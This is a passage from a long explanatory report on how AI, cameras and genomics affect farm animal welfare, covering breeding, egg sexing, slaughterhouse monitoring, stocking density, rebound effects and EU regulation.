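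Breeding can also worsen problems that the index leaves out. Birds bred for fast growth have large appetites throughout life, but farms ration the feed of the broilers' parents, leaving them hungry. Improving the broilers' legs doesn't reduce that hunger. Breeders could select for a different growth curve, but Neeteson and colleagues say this would greatly reduce the broilers' growth.

### Cameras and DNA make selection faster

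Scoring birds' gait by eye is slow and, as with cows, inconsistent. Van der Sluis, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) worked with the breeding company Cobb on *Top-view walking features as proxy for walking ability in broilers*, filming 595 female broilers from above as they walked along a corridor. Software located each bird in every frame, then measured its speed and counted its steps. Among birds of average weight, the best walkers took about 16 steps and the worst about 33.

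Genes accounted for 15% of the variation between birds in step count (a heritability of 0.15), compared with 25% for the human scores. A bird's step count is therefore a weaker guide to its genes than a human score, but a company could film far more birds than observers could score. The researchers still want to check that selecting birds on these measures wouldn't harm other traits.

Genomic prediction adds information from DNA. Aviagen reads about 50,000 markers in a bird's genome and uses a statistical model, based on birds with known records, to estimate the breeding values of young birds. This helps most with traits that breeders can't yet measure in those birds. Two sisters have the same pedigree, but their DNA can indicate which will lay more eggs. Neeteson and colleagues report that DNA data make predictions 7 to 22% more accurate for growth, feed efficiency, breast meat and muscle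 disorders, and 17 to 34% more accurate for reproduction.

Geneticists calculate the expected progress in a trait as:

*Progress per generation = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation*

If selection accuracy rises by 20%, genetic progress also rises by 20%, whichever traits the breeding company has chosen. Lameness therefore falls sooner if the company gives enough weight to leg health, and increases sooner if it gives none. Open Philanthropy has a similar concern that automated measurement will help breeders produce chickens that grow faster than their bodies can support.

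Breeders can also change how animals cope with their housing. Utrecht University's *Analysing eighteen thousand chicken videos* describes a project with the breeding company Hendrix Genetics that uses cameras to select hens for breeding that are comfortable in large groups. Such hens would probably suffer less in a big barn, though critics of intensive farming could object that this changes the hen to suit the barn.

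The breeding company decides how much weight to give each trait, with its customers in mind. Most of the cost of choosing a slower-growing breed falls on farmers, and then on retailers and shoppers if farmers can raise their prices. The slowest-growing Aviagen broiler in one comparison needed 0.62 kilograms more feed per kilogram of live weight than the company's standard birds. It also had less breast meat, so producers would have to raise and kill more birds of the same slaughter weight to supply the same amount. A buyer who wants both fewer lame chickens and fewer chickens killed has to weigh one goal against the other.

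### Sexing eggs before they hatch

Breeding chickens specifically to lay eggs also created the egg industry's surplus males. Males of these breeds don't lay eggs and grow too little meat to be worth raising, so hatcheries suffocate or grind them soon after they hatch. Machines can now identify male eggs during incubation, so hatcheries can remove them before they hatch.

AgFunderNews' *In-ovo sexing hits 40% penetration in the EU* compares the main methods. The German company Orbem scans each egg with magnetic resonance imaging on day 11 or 12, and AI interprets the image in under a second. Orbem reports 99.5% accuracy at up to 24,000 eggs an hour. Another machine, Cheggy, detects the colour of the embryo's feathers through the shell, which works only for breeds that lay brown eggs. How much suffering these machines prevent depends on what an embryo can feel when it is sexed, so sexing it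 earlier is safer. A newer company, Omegga, says it can sex eggs by the end of day six.

Egg sexing is now common in Europe, though Open Philanthropy once gave it as an example of a welfare technology that the industry had largely shunned. Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing* (2026) estimates that 40% of the EU's commercial laying hens on 1 June 2026 came from sexed eggs, up from 34% in April 2025. In the United States the share was below 1%, although producers with more than 4% of the country's hens had announced a switch. Innovate Animal Ag promotes the technology, and most of its data come from the machines' suppliers.

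Much of the difference is due to law. Germany and France have banned the killing of male chicks, and Italy's ban takes effect in January 2027. But Norway reached about 52% and Switzerland at least 85% without a ban. Each country needs only two machines to cover its whole egg supply, so agreement among a few companies was enough.

Retailers can also hold the technology back. Most Dutch hatcheries already have the machines, because they sell chicks to Germany. According to Orbem, they could convert the whole domestic supply, but Dutch retailers have resisted a cost of about one cent per egg. A hen lays roughly 440 eggs in 18 months, so avoiding the killing of one male chick for each hen adds a little over 4 dollars or euros per hen. Cheggy's maker says large American retailers like the idea but won't pay extra for it.

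Governments and egg buyers largely determine whether hatcheries use in-ovo sexing machines. Who pays for the sexing varies. The American brand NestFresh absorbs the cost as part of its marketing. UkrAgroConsult's *French finance system for in-ovo sexing collapses* reports that a shared funding scheme in France has ended, leaving farmers free to pass the cost along the supply chain. A national ban on killing male chicks can also leave out imported hens, as in Italy, where egg farms will still be able to buy hens from countries whose hatcheries kill the males.

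### Planning the journey to slaughter

Software that weighs pigs helps a farm choose a slaughter date, and route-planning software can then assign a lorry and a collection time. A typical route planner minimizes distance, driver hours or the number of vehicles. The animals' journey time affects the plan only if someone adds a limit or a penalty for it.

Suppose a haulier must collect 60 pigs from each of three farms. One lorry could collect them all in a single loop for €500, with the pigs from each farm spending 5, 4 and 2 hours on board. Two lorries would cost €650 and cut those times to 2.5, 2 and 2 hours, saving 270 pig-hours of travel for an extra €150. Planning software that minimizes cost would choose the loop unless the rules prohibited five-hour journeys or someone assigned a cost of at least 56 cents to each pig-hour. These figures leave out the weather. A route can cost the same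 at five in the morning as at two in the afternoon, when it may be much hotter.

The Dutch government will lower the maximum temperature for animal transport to 30 °C from 1 April 2027, according to *Dierenwelzijn* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministry of Agriculture. On hotter days, hauliers may still transport animals if they can show that their lorries keep the air around the animals below 30 °C. Slaughterhouses can already ask to start two hours early when the local forecast reaches 33 °C, so that animals travel while it's cooler. Inspection then begins at 2 a.m. in poultry plants and 4 a.m. in plants that kill cattle and pigs.

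The industry warns that barns could become overcrowded if farms can't send animals away during a long heatwave. The ministry accepts this concern but says farmers can plan to raise fewer animals in summer. Software that combines growth and weather predictions could also help farms send some animals before the heat arrives. But inspectors work the early shifts voluntarily, so the authorities may have to refuse some requests, and better routes wouldn't change that.

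Under the new rule, the government sets the limit, hauliers pay for cooled lorries, and farmers bear the cost of emptier barns. No one can measure the rule's effect on the animals until it has been in force for a summer.

### Faster slaughter lines

The equipment maker Meyn is using AI to automate chicken slaughter, according to Plant Based News. Automation can make slaughter faster, which increases the number of animals that suffer from mistakes, but it can also make it more consistent, which reduces that number. Suppose a line kills 10,000 chickens an hour and fails to stun 1% of them, or 100 birds, properly. A new line running at 12,000 an hour would fail to stun 120 properly at the same failure rate, or 60 if it also halved that rate.

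A faster line also leaves less time to notice a conscious bird. One bird passes every 0.36 seconds at 10,000 birds an hour, and every 0.3 seconds at 12,000. The Dutch Ministry of Agriculture says that since September 2023, audits have examined the risks created by each slaughterhouse's line speed and how the company deals with them. The slaughterhouse chooses the speed within the rules and loses output if it has to slow down.

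Slaughterhouses already use many sensors, but *Advies over toepassing sensortechnologie dierenwelzijn slachthuizen* (2022), a report by the Dutch food safety inspectorate (NVWA), found that commercial systems focused much more on food safety and product quality than on animal welfare. It also found that most systems in use had no external validation. Two exceptions were a camera that scores foot sores on chickens and one that finds ear and tail injuries on pigs. Both examine animals after death and provide evidence of how they lived on the farm.

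### The Dutch cameras

AI4Animals is a camera system for slaughterhouses that the consultancy Deloitte developed with the meat company Vion and two animal welfare organizations. It addresses the problem that plants record hundreds of hours of video, but staff watch only a small random sample.

Deloitte's *AI4Animals* describes a system in which a model first detects animals, people and objects in the footage, and rules then flag movements that suggest a problem. A pig that stays behind while the others move on may be lame or exhausted. Pigs may be under stress if a person walks against their flow or a group of them gets stuck in a passage. Other modules check how workers use the mobile stunner and look for signs of life in animals that should be dead. The system saves the suspicious clips and compares trends between plants.

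Vion says in *AI camera system* that the plant's own animal welfare officer reviews the clips every day. Eyes on Animals, one of the welfare organizations involved, says the officer or manager can then take corrective action. Neither describes an automatic report to the inspectorate, so the company that committed a violation is the first to decide how to respond.

Published results are limited. In the presentation *AI4Animals*, Schumacher (2025), the Deloitte manager responsible for the product, describes a slaughterhouse where pigs kept getting stuck. The footage showed that the main causes were poorly coordinated unloading by lorry drivers and the use of paddles to drive the pigs. The company changed the unloading procedure and phased out paddles, and Schumacher reports a "significant reduction of bottlenecks". The presentation also quotes a professor's judgement that the system is valid,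 and says plants changed their rules on using prods. As on the M&S dairy farms, people acted on the causes of stress, but Schumacher doesn't report how many bottlenecks occurred before and after the changes, or how many problems the system misses.

Better data exist on slaughterhouse cameras without AI. About 90 Dutch slaughterhouses agreed to let inspectors watch their footage, and NVWA's *Cameratoezicht dierenwelzijn in slachthuizen* evaluates the results. In the first half of 2021, inspectors carried out 616 camera inspections, found 129 irregularities and wrote 28 formal reports, which can lead to a warning or a fine. Violations included kicking cattle, dragging a goat by its horns and cutting the head off a cow that still showed signs of life.

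| Animals | Camera inspections | Irregularities | Formal reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle, pigs, sheep and goats | 478 | 122 | 28 |
| Poultry | 138 | 7 | 0 |

For cattle, pigs, sheep and goats, 5.9% of camera inspections led to a formal report, compared with 0.08% of other welfare checks. This gap probably exaggerates the cameras' advantage, because each camera inspection involves about two hours of video from different days and places and so probably covers more than an ordinary check. The absence of reports for poultry may reflect where the cameras were. They mainly showed whether staff carried out welfare checks, and inspectors wanted more cameras, including at the point of slaughter.

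Inspectors visited the large plants twice a month, so they watched about four hours of video from each. AI could help them search the rest, but slaughterhouses own the footage, keep it for 28 days and have refused to let inspectors view it remotely. In April 2026 the ministry planned to resume work on a bill that would make cameras compulsory in all but very small slaughterhouses. Under the bill, workers' faces would be blurred, and inspectors could view footage remotely and eventually use AI. The Dutch data protection authority had questioned whether a general requirement was necessary.

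According to the 2022 report, AI would probably guide inspectors rather than replace them for some years. European law requires an official vet to carry out or supervise the checks, and many welfare rules are too vague for software to apply. For example, a camera system can count how often a worker uses a prod, but a person has to judge whether the worker should have avoided using it.

The slaughterhouse therefore decides which deviations are worth correcting. It also pays most of the cost through licence fees, while animal welfare organizations help fund new features. Vion also has commercial uses for such technology. *Use of sensors, vision technology and AI to assess animal welfare* (Klont, Kurt and Bouwknegt, 2025) lists AI4Animals and a microphone for stress calls alongside devices that measure fat and muscle. Vion can use the fat measurements to earn more from each carcass, whereas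 slower unloading may cost it money.

### Does less waste mean fewer animals?

Shops throw away meat when they order more than they sell. Forecasting software predicts demand from past sales, the weather, holidays and promotions, so shops can keep less spare stock. But they also want to avoid empty shelves, and how much meat they waste depends on how much spare stock they keep to prevent them.

Suppose a retailer buys a chicken for $4 and sells it for $6. An unsold bird loses $4 and a missed sale loses $2, so the retailer should order another bird only if the chance of selling it is above two-thirds. If the retailer also fears that a disappointed customer will shop elsewhere, and values that lost business at $10, ordering another bird makes sense whenever the chance is above one-quarter. The same forecast then leads to much more waste, and neither calculation includes any value for the chicken's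 life beyond its price.

Even a large percentage cut in waste reduces the number of animals by a much smaller percentage. A shop that orders 1,000 chickens and sells 950 wastes 50. If better forecasts cut its waste by 20%, it wastes 40 and orders 990, which is 1% fewer chickens. If it then sells ten more because its shelves are fuller or its prices are lower, it orders 1,000 again. Klont and colleagues also credit sensors and AI with reducing waste in Vion's supply chain, but they give no figure for estimating how many fewer pigs it needs as a result.

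A percentage reduction in a whole shop's food waste can also be misleading, because most of the reduction may be in bread or vegetables. The number of animals involved depends on the kind of meat. If a chicken provides 2 kilograms of meat and a steer 250, avoiding a tonne of waste corresponds to 500 chickens or four steers. But fewer animals die only if farms raise fewer in response to the shop's smaller orders. A supplier could sell the surplus to another buyer, and customers may throw away meat that the shop discounted on its last day.

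The retailer sets the balance between waste and empty shelves, and loses money when it gets that balance wrong. It could also buy from farms with better welfare, but would then have to absorb the extra cost or persuade shoppers to pay it. Robert Yaman, who heads Innovate Animal Ag, expects AI shopping assistants to help by finding products that match customers' values without making them study labels. That would reward better farms only if the assistants had reliable information about how the animals lived.

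Meat companies also try to get more from each carcass. Vion combines farm and processing data to predict meat yield and decide how best to use each pig. If it got 2% more saleable meat from each pig, it could supply the same amount with about 2% fewer pigs, but the lower cost could lead people to buy more pork.

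## Will cheaper production mean more animals?

If AI makes meat cheaper to produce, farmers may put more animals in each barn, and shoppers may buy more meat. Critics of automation expect both, and think the harm will outweigh any benefit each animal gets from monitoring. Crowding and demand need separate responses, because limiting the number of animals in each barn doesn't limit how many barns farmers build.

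### How many birds to put in a barn

FAO's *Production response* gives farmers a general rule for intensification: keep adding an input as long as it earns more than it costs. Each extra chicken brings in money, but it also makes the others slightly less profitable, because crowding spreads disease and slows growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird would earn €1 if crowding did no harm, and that its earnings fall by 3 cents for every bird per square metre. If *d* is the number of birds per square metre:

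*Profit per square metre = d × (1 − 0.03d)*

Going from 10 birds to 11 raises the profit from €7.00 to €7.37. Going from 16 to 17 adds one cent, and an eighteenth bird lowers the profit. The most profitable density is about 17 birds, where the average profit per bird is about 50 cents.

Now suppose that better ventilation and earlier detection of disease halve the penalty to 1.5 cents.

| | Birds per square metre | Earnings per bird | Profit per square metre |
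|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 17 | €0.50 | €8.33 |
| After, with no limit on density | 33 | €0.50 | €16.67 |
| After, with density capped at the old level | 17 | €0.75 | €12.50 |

The technology halves the harm that each neighbour does to a bird. Without a cap, the farmer then doubles the number of birds (the exact densities are 16.7 and 33.3), so crowding harms each bird as much as before. With a cap, the technology improves each bird's condition instead of adding more birds, and the farmer earns 75 cents per bird. Profit still rises by half, so the farmer has a good reason to buy the equipment.

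The result holds even if the penalty doesn't rise in a straight line. If the harm grew with the square of the density, halving the penalty would raise the best density by 41% instead of 100%, but earnings per bird would again be unchanged. Savings unrelated to space can also increase crowding. If cheaper feed added 10 cents to earnings per bird, the best density under the original penalty would rise from 16.7 to 18.3.

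Most importantly, though, earnings per bird don't measure welfare. They can rise because fewer birds fall ill, but also because the fans use less electricity, which doesn't matter to the birds. Crowding can also harm a bird without costing the farmer anything. Going from 17 to 33 birds per square metre cuts each bird's floor space from about a sheet of A4 paper to less than half a sheet, but earnings per bird stay the same. The example also assumes that the price of chicken stays constant. If every farm doubled its output, the price would fall and farmers would stock fewer birds than the formula suggests.

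Lewis Bollard, who led farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave Dwarkesh Patel a similar account of the industry's reasoning in *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence* (2025). He said that packing twice as many animals into a barn is profitable even if 10% more of them die.

*Animal welfare and efficient farming* (2016) acknowledges that many people blame poor welfare on the drive to raise more animals in less space, but it is more hopeful, suggesting that new technology, genetics and management may resolve conflicts between welfare and production. In the example above, the conflict is resolved only when something stops the farmer from adding birds.

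### What density laws allow

The European Union has limited how densely farms can stock broilers since its 2007 directive on meat chickens (2007/43/EC). The basic limit is 33 kilograms of live bird per square metre. Countries may let a farm go up to 39 kilograms if it documents its housing and keeps ammonia, carbon dioxide, heat and humidity within set bounds. They may allow 42 kilograms if the farm also has a clean inspection record and low mortality in at least seven consecutive flocks. Mortality counts as low if it is below 1% plus 0.06% for each day of the birds' age at slaughter, which is 3.52% for birds slaughtered at 42 days.

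| Limit or recommendation for broilers | Kilograms per square metre |
|---|---|
| Advice of the European Food Safety Authority, 2023 | 11 |
| Better Chicken Commitment, a voluntary pledge by food companies | 30 |
| EU, basic limit | 33 |
| EU, with documented climate control | 39 |
| EU, with low mortality as well | 42 |

If birds weigh 2.5 kilograms, the top EU limit is about 17 per square metre, the same as the cap in the invented example. Unlike that cap, the EU limit can change with a farm's death rate, so monitoring that reduces deaths can allow the farm to crowd its birds more.

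The European farm in the 2025 camera study by Dawkins and colleagues lost an average of 3.99% of its birds by day 42, slightly too many to qualify for the top limit on stocking density. If monitoring cut mortality to 3.5% on a similar farm with a 1,500-square-metre house, the farm could move from 39 to 42 kilograms per square metre and send 25,200 birds to slaughter from each flock instead of 23,400. Deaths per flock would fall from about 970 to 910, but every surviving bird would have 7% less room. A government could reward low mortality without this side effect by paying the farm instead of letting it stock more birds.

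Accurate weighing can have a similar effect. A farmer who knows the flock's weight only to within 5% has to stay about 5% below the legal limit to be sure of obeying it. With a camera accurate to 2%, the same farmer could legally keep about 3% more birds.

Animal Law Europe's *A Lifetime of Suffering*, an advocacy brief, criticizes the directive for allowing overcrowding and for not requiring barns to contain anything that encourages birds to be active. The directive may be revised. Goodlede's *EU Cage-Free Farming Legislation Moves Closer to Reality* reports that the European Commission's Livestock Strategy promised proposals on laying hens and broilers by the end of 2026 and on pigs in the second quarter of 2027.

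In November 2026, most attention was on hen cages. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) described leaked plans for a 12-year transition, while NeXus Avicultura's *La UE desprioriza la posible prohibición de las jaulas* (2026) noted that the Commission's 2027 work programme didn't mention cages. On 25 November, campaigners who had gathered nearly 1.4 million signatures won a court case over the Commission's delay, a ruling that Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026) reported as a landmark. Broilers in the EU don't usually live in cages, so a cage ban would do little for them. It is still unclear whether the broiler proposal will lower the density limits or keep the bonus for low mortality.

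Strict rules in one country can also move production to another. *Five insights from farm animal economics* (Gould, 2025) gives the example of Britain, where local groups have blocked new chicken farms. Demand for chicken rose by 24% between 2012 and 2022, and imports almost doubled. A density limit that raised costs could have the same result unless it also covered imported meat. California took that approach with Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018. It bans the sale of eggs and pork from caged and crated animals, wherever they were raised. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023, a decision Bollard discusses in the interview *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming* (2024).

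### From cheaper feed to more chickens

A rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper and people then consume more of it. For chicken, the size of the effect depends on how much AI cuts farm costs, how much of the shop price those costs make up, how much of the saving companies pass on, and how much more chicken shoppers buy when the price falls.

The table gives a rough estimate of the first of these. The feed share is close to the two-thirds reported for fattening pigs, and the feed saving is close to the 4.6% that the University of Alberta's feeding station achieved with breeding birds. The other figures are guesses.

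| Cost | Share of the farm's costs | Saving from AI | Effect on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 65% | 5% | −3.25% |
| Labour | 5% | 30% | −1.5% |
| Disease and deaths | 5% | 20% | −1% |
| New equipment | | | +0.75% |
| **Total** | | | **−5%** |

Most of the saving comes from feed, even though AI cuts labour by a much larger share. If farm costs make up half of the shop price and companies pass on the whole saving, chicken becomes 2.5% cheaper.

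Price elasticity is the percentage by which consumption changes when the price rises by 1%. Andreyeva, Long and Brownell (2010) reviewed US studies in *The Impact of Food Prices on Consumption* and found average elasticities of −0.68 for poultry and −0.27 for eggs. At these elasticities, people would buy about 1.7% more chicken and 0.7% more eggs if prices fell by 2.5%. Farmers in the EU raise at least six billion chickens a year for meat, so a 1.7% increase would be about 100 million birds. If companies kept half of the saving as profit, the increase would be about 50 million.

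That is a very large number of animals, but it is small compared with the growth already under way. Slaughterhouses worldwide killed 1.85% more land animals in 2024 than in 2023. On these assumptions, the rebound from AI would happen once and add less than a year's ordinary growth, so rising incomes and populations matter more.

The estimate would be higher if AI cut costs by much more than better feeding does. If robots and cheaper buildings eventually halved farm costs, the price of chicken would fall by a quarter. At the same elasticity, people would then buy about 22% more chicken, or 1.3 billion more birds a year in the EU. People in poorer countries also tend to respond more strongly to food prices than Americans do, and consumption has more room to grow there.

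Cheaper chicken can increase the number of animals farmed even if people eat no more meat in total, because they may eat chicken instead of beef. Beef requires the fewest animals for a given amount of meat, according to Open Philanthropy. If a chicken yields 2 kilograms of meat, a family that replaces 10 kilograms of beef a year with chicken eats five more chickens a year and a small fraction of a steer less.

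Shoppers switch between meats when relative prices change. Gould reports that when the Danish municipality of Aarhus tested a carbon tax on meat in 2022, beef purchases fell by 40% and demand shifted to other meat. AI could cause a similar shift if it cuts costs more in closed chicken houses than on open cattle pasture, which seems likely because a closed house is easier to automate.

### When efficiency means fewer animals

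The rebound looks different when technology gets more food out of each animal:

*Animals needed = consumption ÷ output per animal*

American dairy farming is the best example. *Don't Demonize Efficiency in Animal Agriculture* notes that the average cow gave 4,572 pounds of milk a year in 1944 and now gives 24,178, about 5.3 times as much. The population meanwhile grew by a factor of 2.5. If milk consumption per person had stayed at its 1944 level, the country would need fewer than half as many cows. Consumption per person would have had to more than double to cancel that reduction. Breeding, feed, veterinary care and farm management produced most of the gain in milk per cow long before AI. But a cow that gives five times as much milk may have a harder life, so having fewer cows doesn't necessarily mean less suffering.

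The United States has far more broiler chickens alive at any time than it did in 1950, even though birds now grow so fast that each kilogram of meat takes far fewer days of a chicken's life. The number rose because Americans eat much more chicken. They do so partly because it became cheaper, but also because incomes grew and many people switched from beef.

Much of AI's benefit to chicken farms comes from cheaper feeding and labour, which doesn't increase the meat from each bird. Better survival, however, reduces the number of chicks a farm needs. If mortality falls from 4% to 3%, hatcheries have to supply about 1% fewer chicks for the same amount of meat. With the 1.7% rise in consumption, about 0.7% more chicks would still be hatched.

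For shrimp, the gain from better survival could be much larger than the rebound, provided farms don't use better control to crowd more into each pond. If survival to slaughter rises from half to three-quarters, a farm needs a third fewer young shrimp for each tonne it sells. People would have to eat 50% more shrimp to bring the number stocked back to its old level.

### Bigger farms and taller barns

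AI may change the size of farms more than the total number of animals. Software and cameras that cost €20,000 a year add 20 cents per bird on a farm that sells 100,000 birds a year, but 2 cents on one that sells a million.

Pricing can reduce this disadvantage for small farms. *Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (Ryan and Blok, 2026) describes a scenario for Europe in 2032 in which companies supply robots "for free" in exchange for farm data, though larger farms still adopt more AI. Three groups of workshop participants ranked the forces behind adoption, and all three placed labour shortages and the prospect of economic gains among the most likely and most important.

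China has taken consolidation furthest. Two 26-storey buildings in Ezhou hold about 650,000 pigs. Government figures show that farms selling at least 500 pigs a year produced about half of China's pigs in 2018 and about two-thirds in 2023. AI can't explain most of that change. African swine fever, which reached the country in 2018, drove out many small farmers, and the government encouraged large farms to replace them.

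The total number of pigs depends on how much pork people buy, so moving pigs from small farms into towers doesn't by itself mean more pigs. But a company that has paid for a 26-storey building has a strong reason to keep it full even when pork prices are low. Stacking floors saves land, but it gives each pig no more room and makes it harder to let the animals outdoors. A disease outbreak or a failed ventilation system could affect hundreds of thousands of them at once.

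Ryan and Blok's scenario shows how farms could grow while the number of animals falls. In it, Europeans eat less meat, some farms close or switch to crops, and the remaining farmers export more. The numbers of cattle, pigs, sheep and goats decline through 2032. But if the exports replace meat from other countries, part of this decline is only a change in where people eat the animals.

The scenario is a tool for discussion, not a forecast. It rests on a survey with 11 respondents, a half-day workshop with 14 people, and later feedback. The organizers could not recruit farmers for the workshop. Some of the scenario's events are invented, including a 2029 law requiring AI monitoring in slaughterhouses. Its falling animal numbers are simply extrapolated from Eurostat trends up to 2024 and exclude chickens, which make up most of Europe's farmed land animals.

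Participants also stood on one side of the room or the other to show whether they thought AI would do animals more good or more harm. They split evenly, and all but one stood at the back to show that they weren't sure. The exception was confident that AI would do more harm than good.

### Could AI make meat from animals uncompetitive?

AI could also reduce the number of farmed animals by improving alternative proteins, the plant-based, fermented or cell-grown foods meant to replace animal products. In his 2023 newsletter for Open Philanthropy, Bollard described early attempts by two companies, NotCo and Climax Foods. Both said their software could search huge numbers of plant ingredients for combinations that match the taste and texture of animal products. He found it hard to tell how much of this work led to better products and how much to better pitches for investors. AI needs a lot of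 data, and most data on these ingredients was restricted by patents and trade secrets.

AI hasn't yet rescued the business. Sales at Beyond Meat, one of the best-known makers of plant-based burgers, fell from about $465 million in 2021 to $326 million in 2024. Peter McGuinness stepped down as head of its rival Impossible Foods in early 2026, and AgFunder's *Agtech isn't dead, says Syngenta Group Ventures* (2026) called the whole category "beleaguered". Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, has struggled even more. AgFunder's *AI, robotics rewrite agrifood R&D* (2026) reported that a receiver would liquidate the US factory of Believer Meats, one of the companies that had tried to produce it on a large scale.

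Chicken is very hard to undercut on price. A broiler needs about 2 kilograms of grain for each kilogram it gains, and Bollard told Patel that the rest of the process is extremely cheap because the industry has removed everything that costs money, including comfort. So a competitor has to sell for less than twice the price of grain plus a few extra costs. If grain costs 25 cents a kilogram, the feed in a kilogram of chicken costs 50 cents. Precision feeding that saves 5% of the feed would lower the price a competitor has to beat by 2.5 cents.

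Bollard said in 2025 that cultivated meat was not on course to become cheaper than factory-farmed chicken, though he didn't rule it out. There are also obstacles besides price. Many people say they want real meat whatever the alternative tastes like, and seven US states had already banned cultivated meat.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, an essay written for people who expect AI to transform the economy, argues that the advances that make cultivated meat cheaper would make ordinary meat cheaper too. Robots could run chicken farms as well as cell-culture factories, and a better understanding of biology would also help breeders. If a year's supply of animal meat cost $10 and cultivated meat cost $10.25, a rich person would ignore the difference and choose whichever they preferred. The essay cites a figure of only 13% of people who would prefer cultivated meat today.

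The essay puts the chance that AI leads to workable cultivated meat at 80%. If that happens, it gives a 40% chance that cultivated meat, or another method without living animals, will supply most of the market. Together, these estimates imply a 32% chance that factory farms become obsolete. The blogger the essay responds to also used 80% for the first step but 70% for the second, which gives 56%. Both writers are guessing, but they disagree about what people will want to eat rather than what AI will be able to do.

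### How Bollard's expectations have changed

In his 2023 newsletter, Bollard was pessimistic about the near term and somewhat more hopeful about the long run. He thought animals' bodies would always limit how efficient factory farming could become, while AI could design new foods from cells much more freely.

A year later he was less sure of that limit. In the 2024 interview he said that AI might work out how to push animals' bodies further while still keeping them alive. The interviewer gave the hypothetical example of a chicken that grows so fast it would develop heart disease at 30 days, which wouldn't matter to the farm if it were slaughtered at 28. Bollard agreed that this was exactly the kind of optimization he meant. He also said AI could help both farms and animals, for example by constantly monitoring birds to stop them from smothering one another when frightened.

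By August 2025 he was warning advocates not to count on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all intellectual work) to end factory farming. He still expected it to speed up the development of both alternative proteins and humane technology. But investors had put billions of dollars into alternative proteins over a few years, while he guessed that humane technology received less than $10 million a year.

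Greater wealth might improve animals' lives where technology alone doesn't. The essay on obsolete farms argues that farms treat animals badly because good treatment costs money, and that this cost will matter less as people get richer. But it concedes that nobody pays for many of the cheap improvements available now. People would have to spend some of their extra wealth on animals' welfare, and laws or certification schemes may have to ensure this.

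### Would new companies farm differently?

In 2026, animal advocates also debated whether AI could replace today's meat companies altogether. New technology usually strengthens large firms, because they can afford to adopt it. Newcomers have a chance when technology changes quickly and gives a large advantage to a very different way of working, and when investors will fund rapid growth. Software alone is unlikely to create these conditions in farming, which is mostly physical work. But if robots greatly reduced the cost of buildings, machines and other robots, a company designed around robots might outcompete one with billions of dollars tied up in older plants and long contracts.

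Advocates who accept this argument conclude that they should spend less effort persuading existing companies and more influencing start-ups while these are small and need money. History gives the argument some support, since factory farming itself replaced traditional farms within a few decades. But the argument depends on robot manufacturing expanding very rapidly, and a campaign that waits for new companies doesn't help the animals on farms now.

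New owners might also want the same things as old ones. A start-up that sold plant-based or cultivated meat would reduce the number of farmed animals if people bought its products instead of conventional meat. But a start-up that raised chickens with robots would probably buy its birds from the same two breeding companies that supply almost every country. If it competed on price, it would also have the same reason as existing producers to add birds for as long as each extra bird increased its profit.

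## Who can change what the systems optimize for

Outsiders can influence farm software by changing its objective, by setting a limit it must stay within, or by supplying information and leaving the decision to the farm. The effect depends heavily on which method they use. For example, wet litter gives broilers sores on their feet, and a hypothetical program has to decide how often to add fresh litter to a house of 20,000 birds.

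| Plan | Profit per flock | Birds with severe foot sores |
|---|---|---|
| No fresh litter | €10,000 | 4,000 |
| Fresh litter once | €9,700 | 1,500 |
| Fresh litter twice | €9,200 | 600 |

A program that maximizes profit adds no litter. Showing the number of sores on a dashboard changes nothing unless someone reacts to it. With a legal limit of 2,000 birds with sores, the program adds litter only once. A charge of 60 cents per affected bird cuts the profit to €7,600 with no added litter, €8,800 with one addition and €8,840 with two, so the program adds litter twice. The charge has to be large enough, because at 20 cents the program would add litter only once. Norway's proposed levy on fish deaths would work the same way.

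### What European law covers

European welfare law mostly sets limits, and the EU is slowly revising them. On 7 July 2026 the European Commission presented a Livestock Strategy that commits it to propose a phase-out of cages and an end to killing male chicks, according to APA-OTS's *EU will Käfighaltung und Kükentöten beenden* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Animal Equality. The strategy covers only some caged species. La Zona Veggie's *La Comisión Europea plantea el fin de las jaulas para algunas especies* (2026) reports that it also promises to review live transport and considers holding imports to EU welfare standards.

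In 2021, the European Commission promised to end cages and gave a timeline. *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, 2026) reports that the court found in November that the Commission had failed in its duty by not updating that timeline, but the ruling doesn't ban anything.

A cage ban would prevent software from cutting costs by keeping animals in cages, even though the ban wouldn't mention AI. It would also address the concern that automation gives cage farms an advantage over farms with better welfare.

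The EU also has a set of animal-based indicators, but uses them mainly for information. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare* (Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission drew up 13 indicators to evaluate welfare policy under its farm subsidies for 2023 to 2027. To get their full subsidies, farmers must also obey the EU's welfare directives on calves, pigs and farmed animals in general. A farm can therefore lose some of its subsidy for breaking a housing rule, but the indicators don't themselves tie its payment to how many of its animals are lame.

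Denmark and Sweden score chickens' feet for sores at slaughter, and a farm with too many severe sores may have to keep fewer birds. This gives the farmer a financial reason to keep the litter dry, and a program that maximizes profit would take it into account.

The EU AI Act does little for animals. It regulates AI according to the danger it poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not farming. Companies must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including serious damage to property, and farm animals are legally property. But if a feeding controller starved a flock, the company would usually not have to report it, because the controller isn't a high-risk system. EU machinery law requires machines to be safe for domestic animals "where appropriate". That could cover a milking robot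 that injures cows, but not one that is safe but designed without regard for their comfort.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes non-human welfare in a list of examples for developers to consider when they look for risks beyond the four they must always assess. Those four include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code names non-human welfare, but calls it one of the code's systemic risks, which makes its place sound stronger than it is. The code is also voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, so it doesn't cover the software in a typical barn.

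### American subsidies for precision farming

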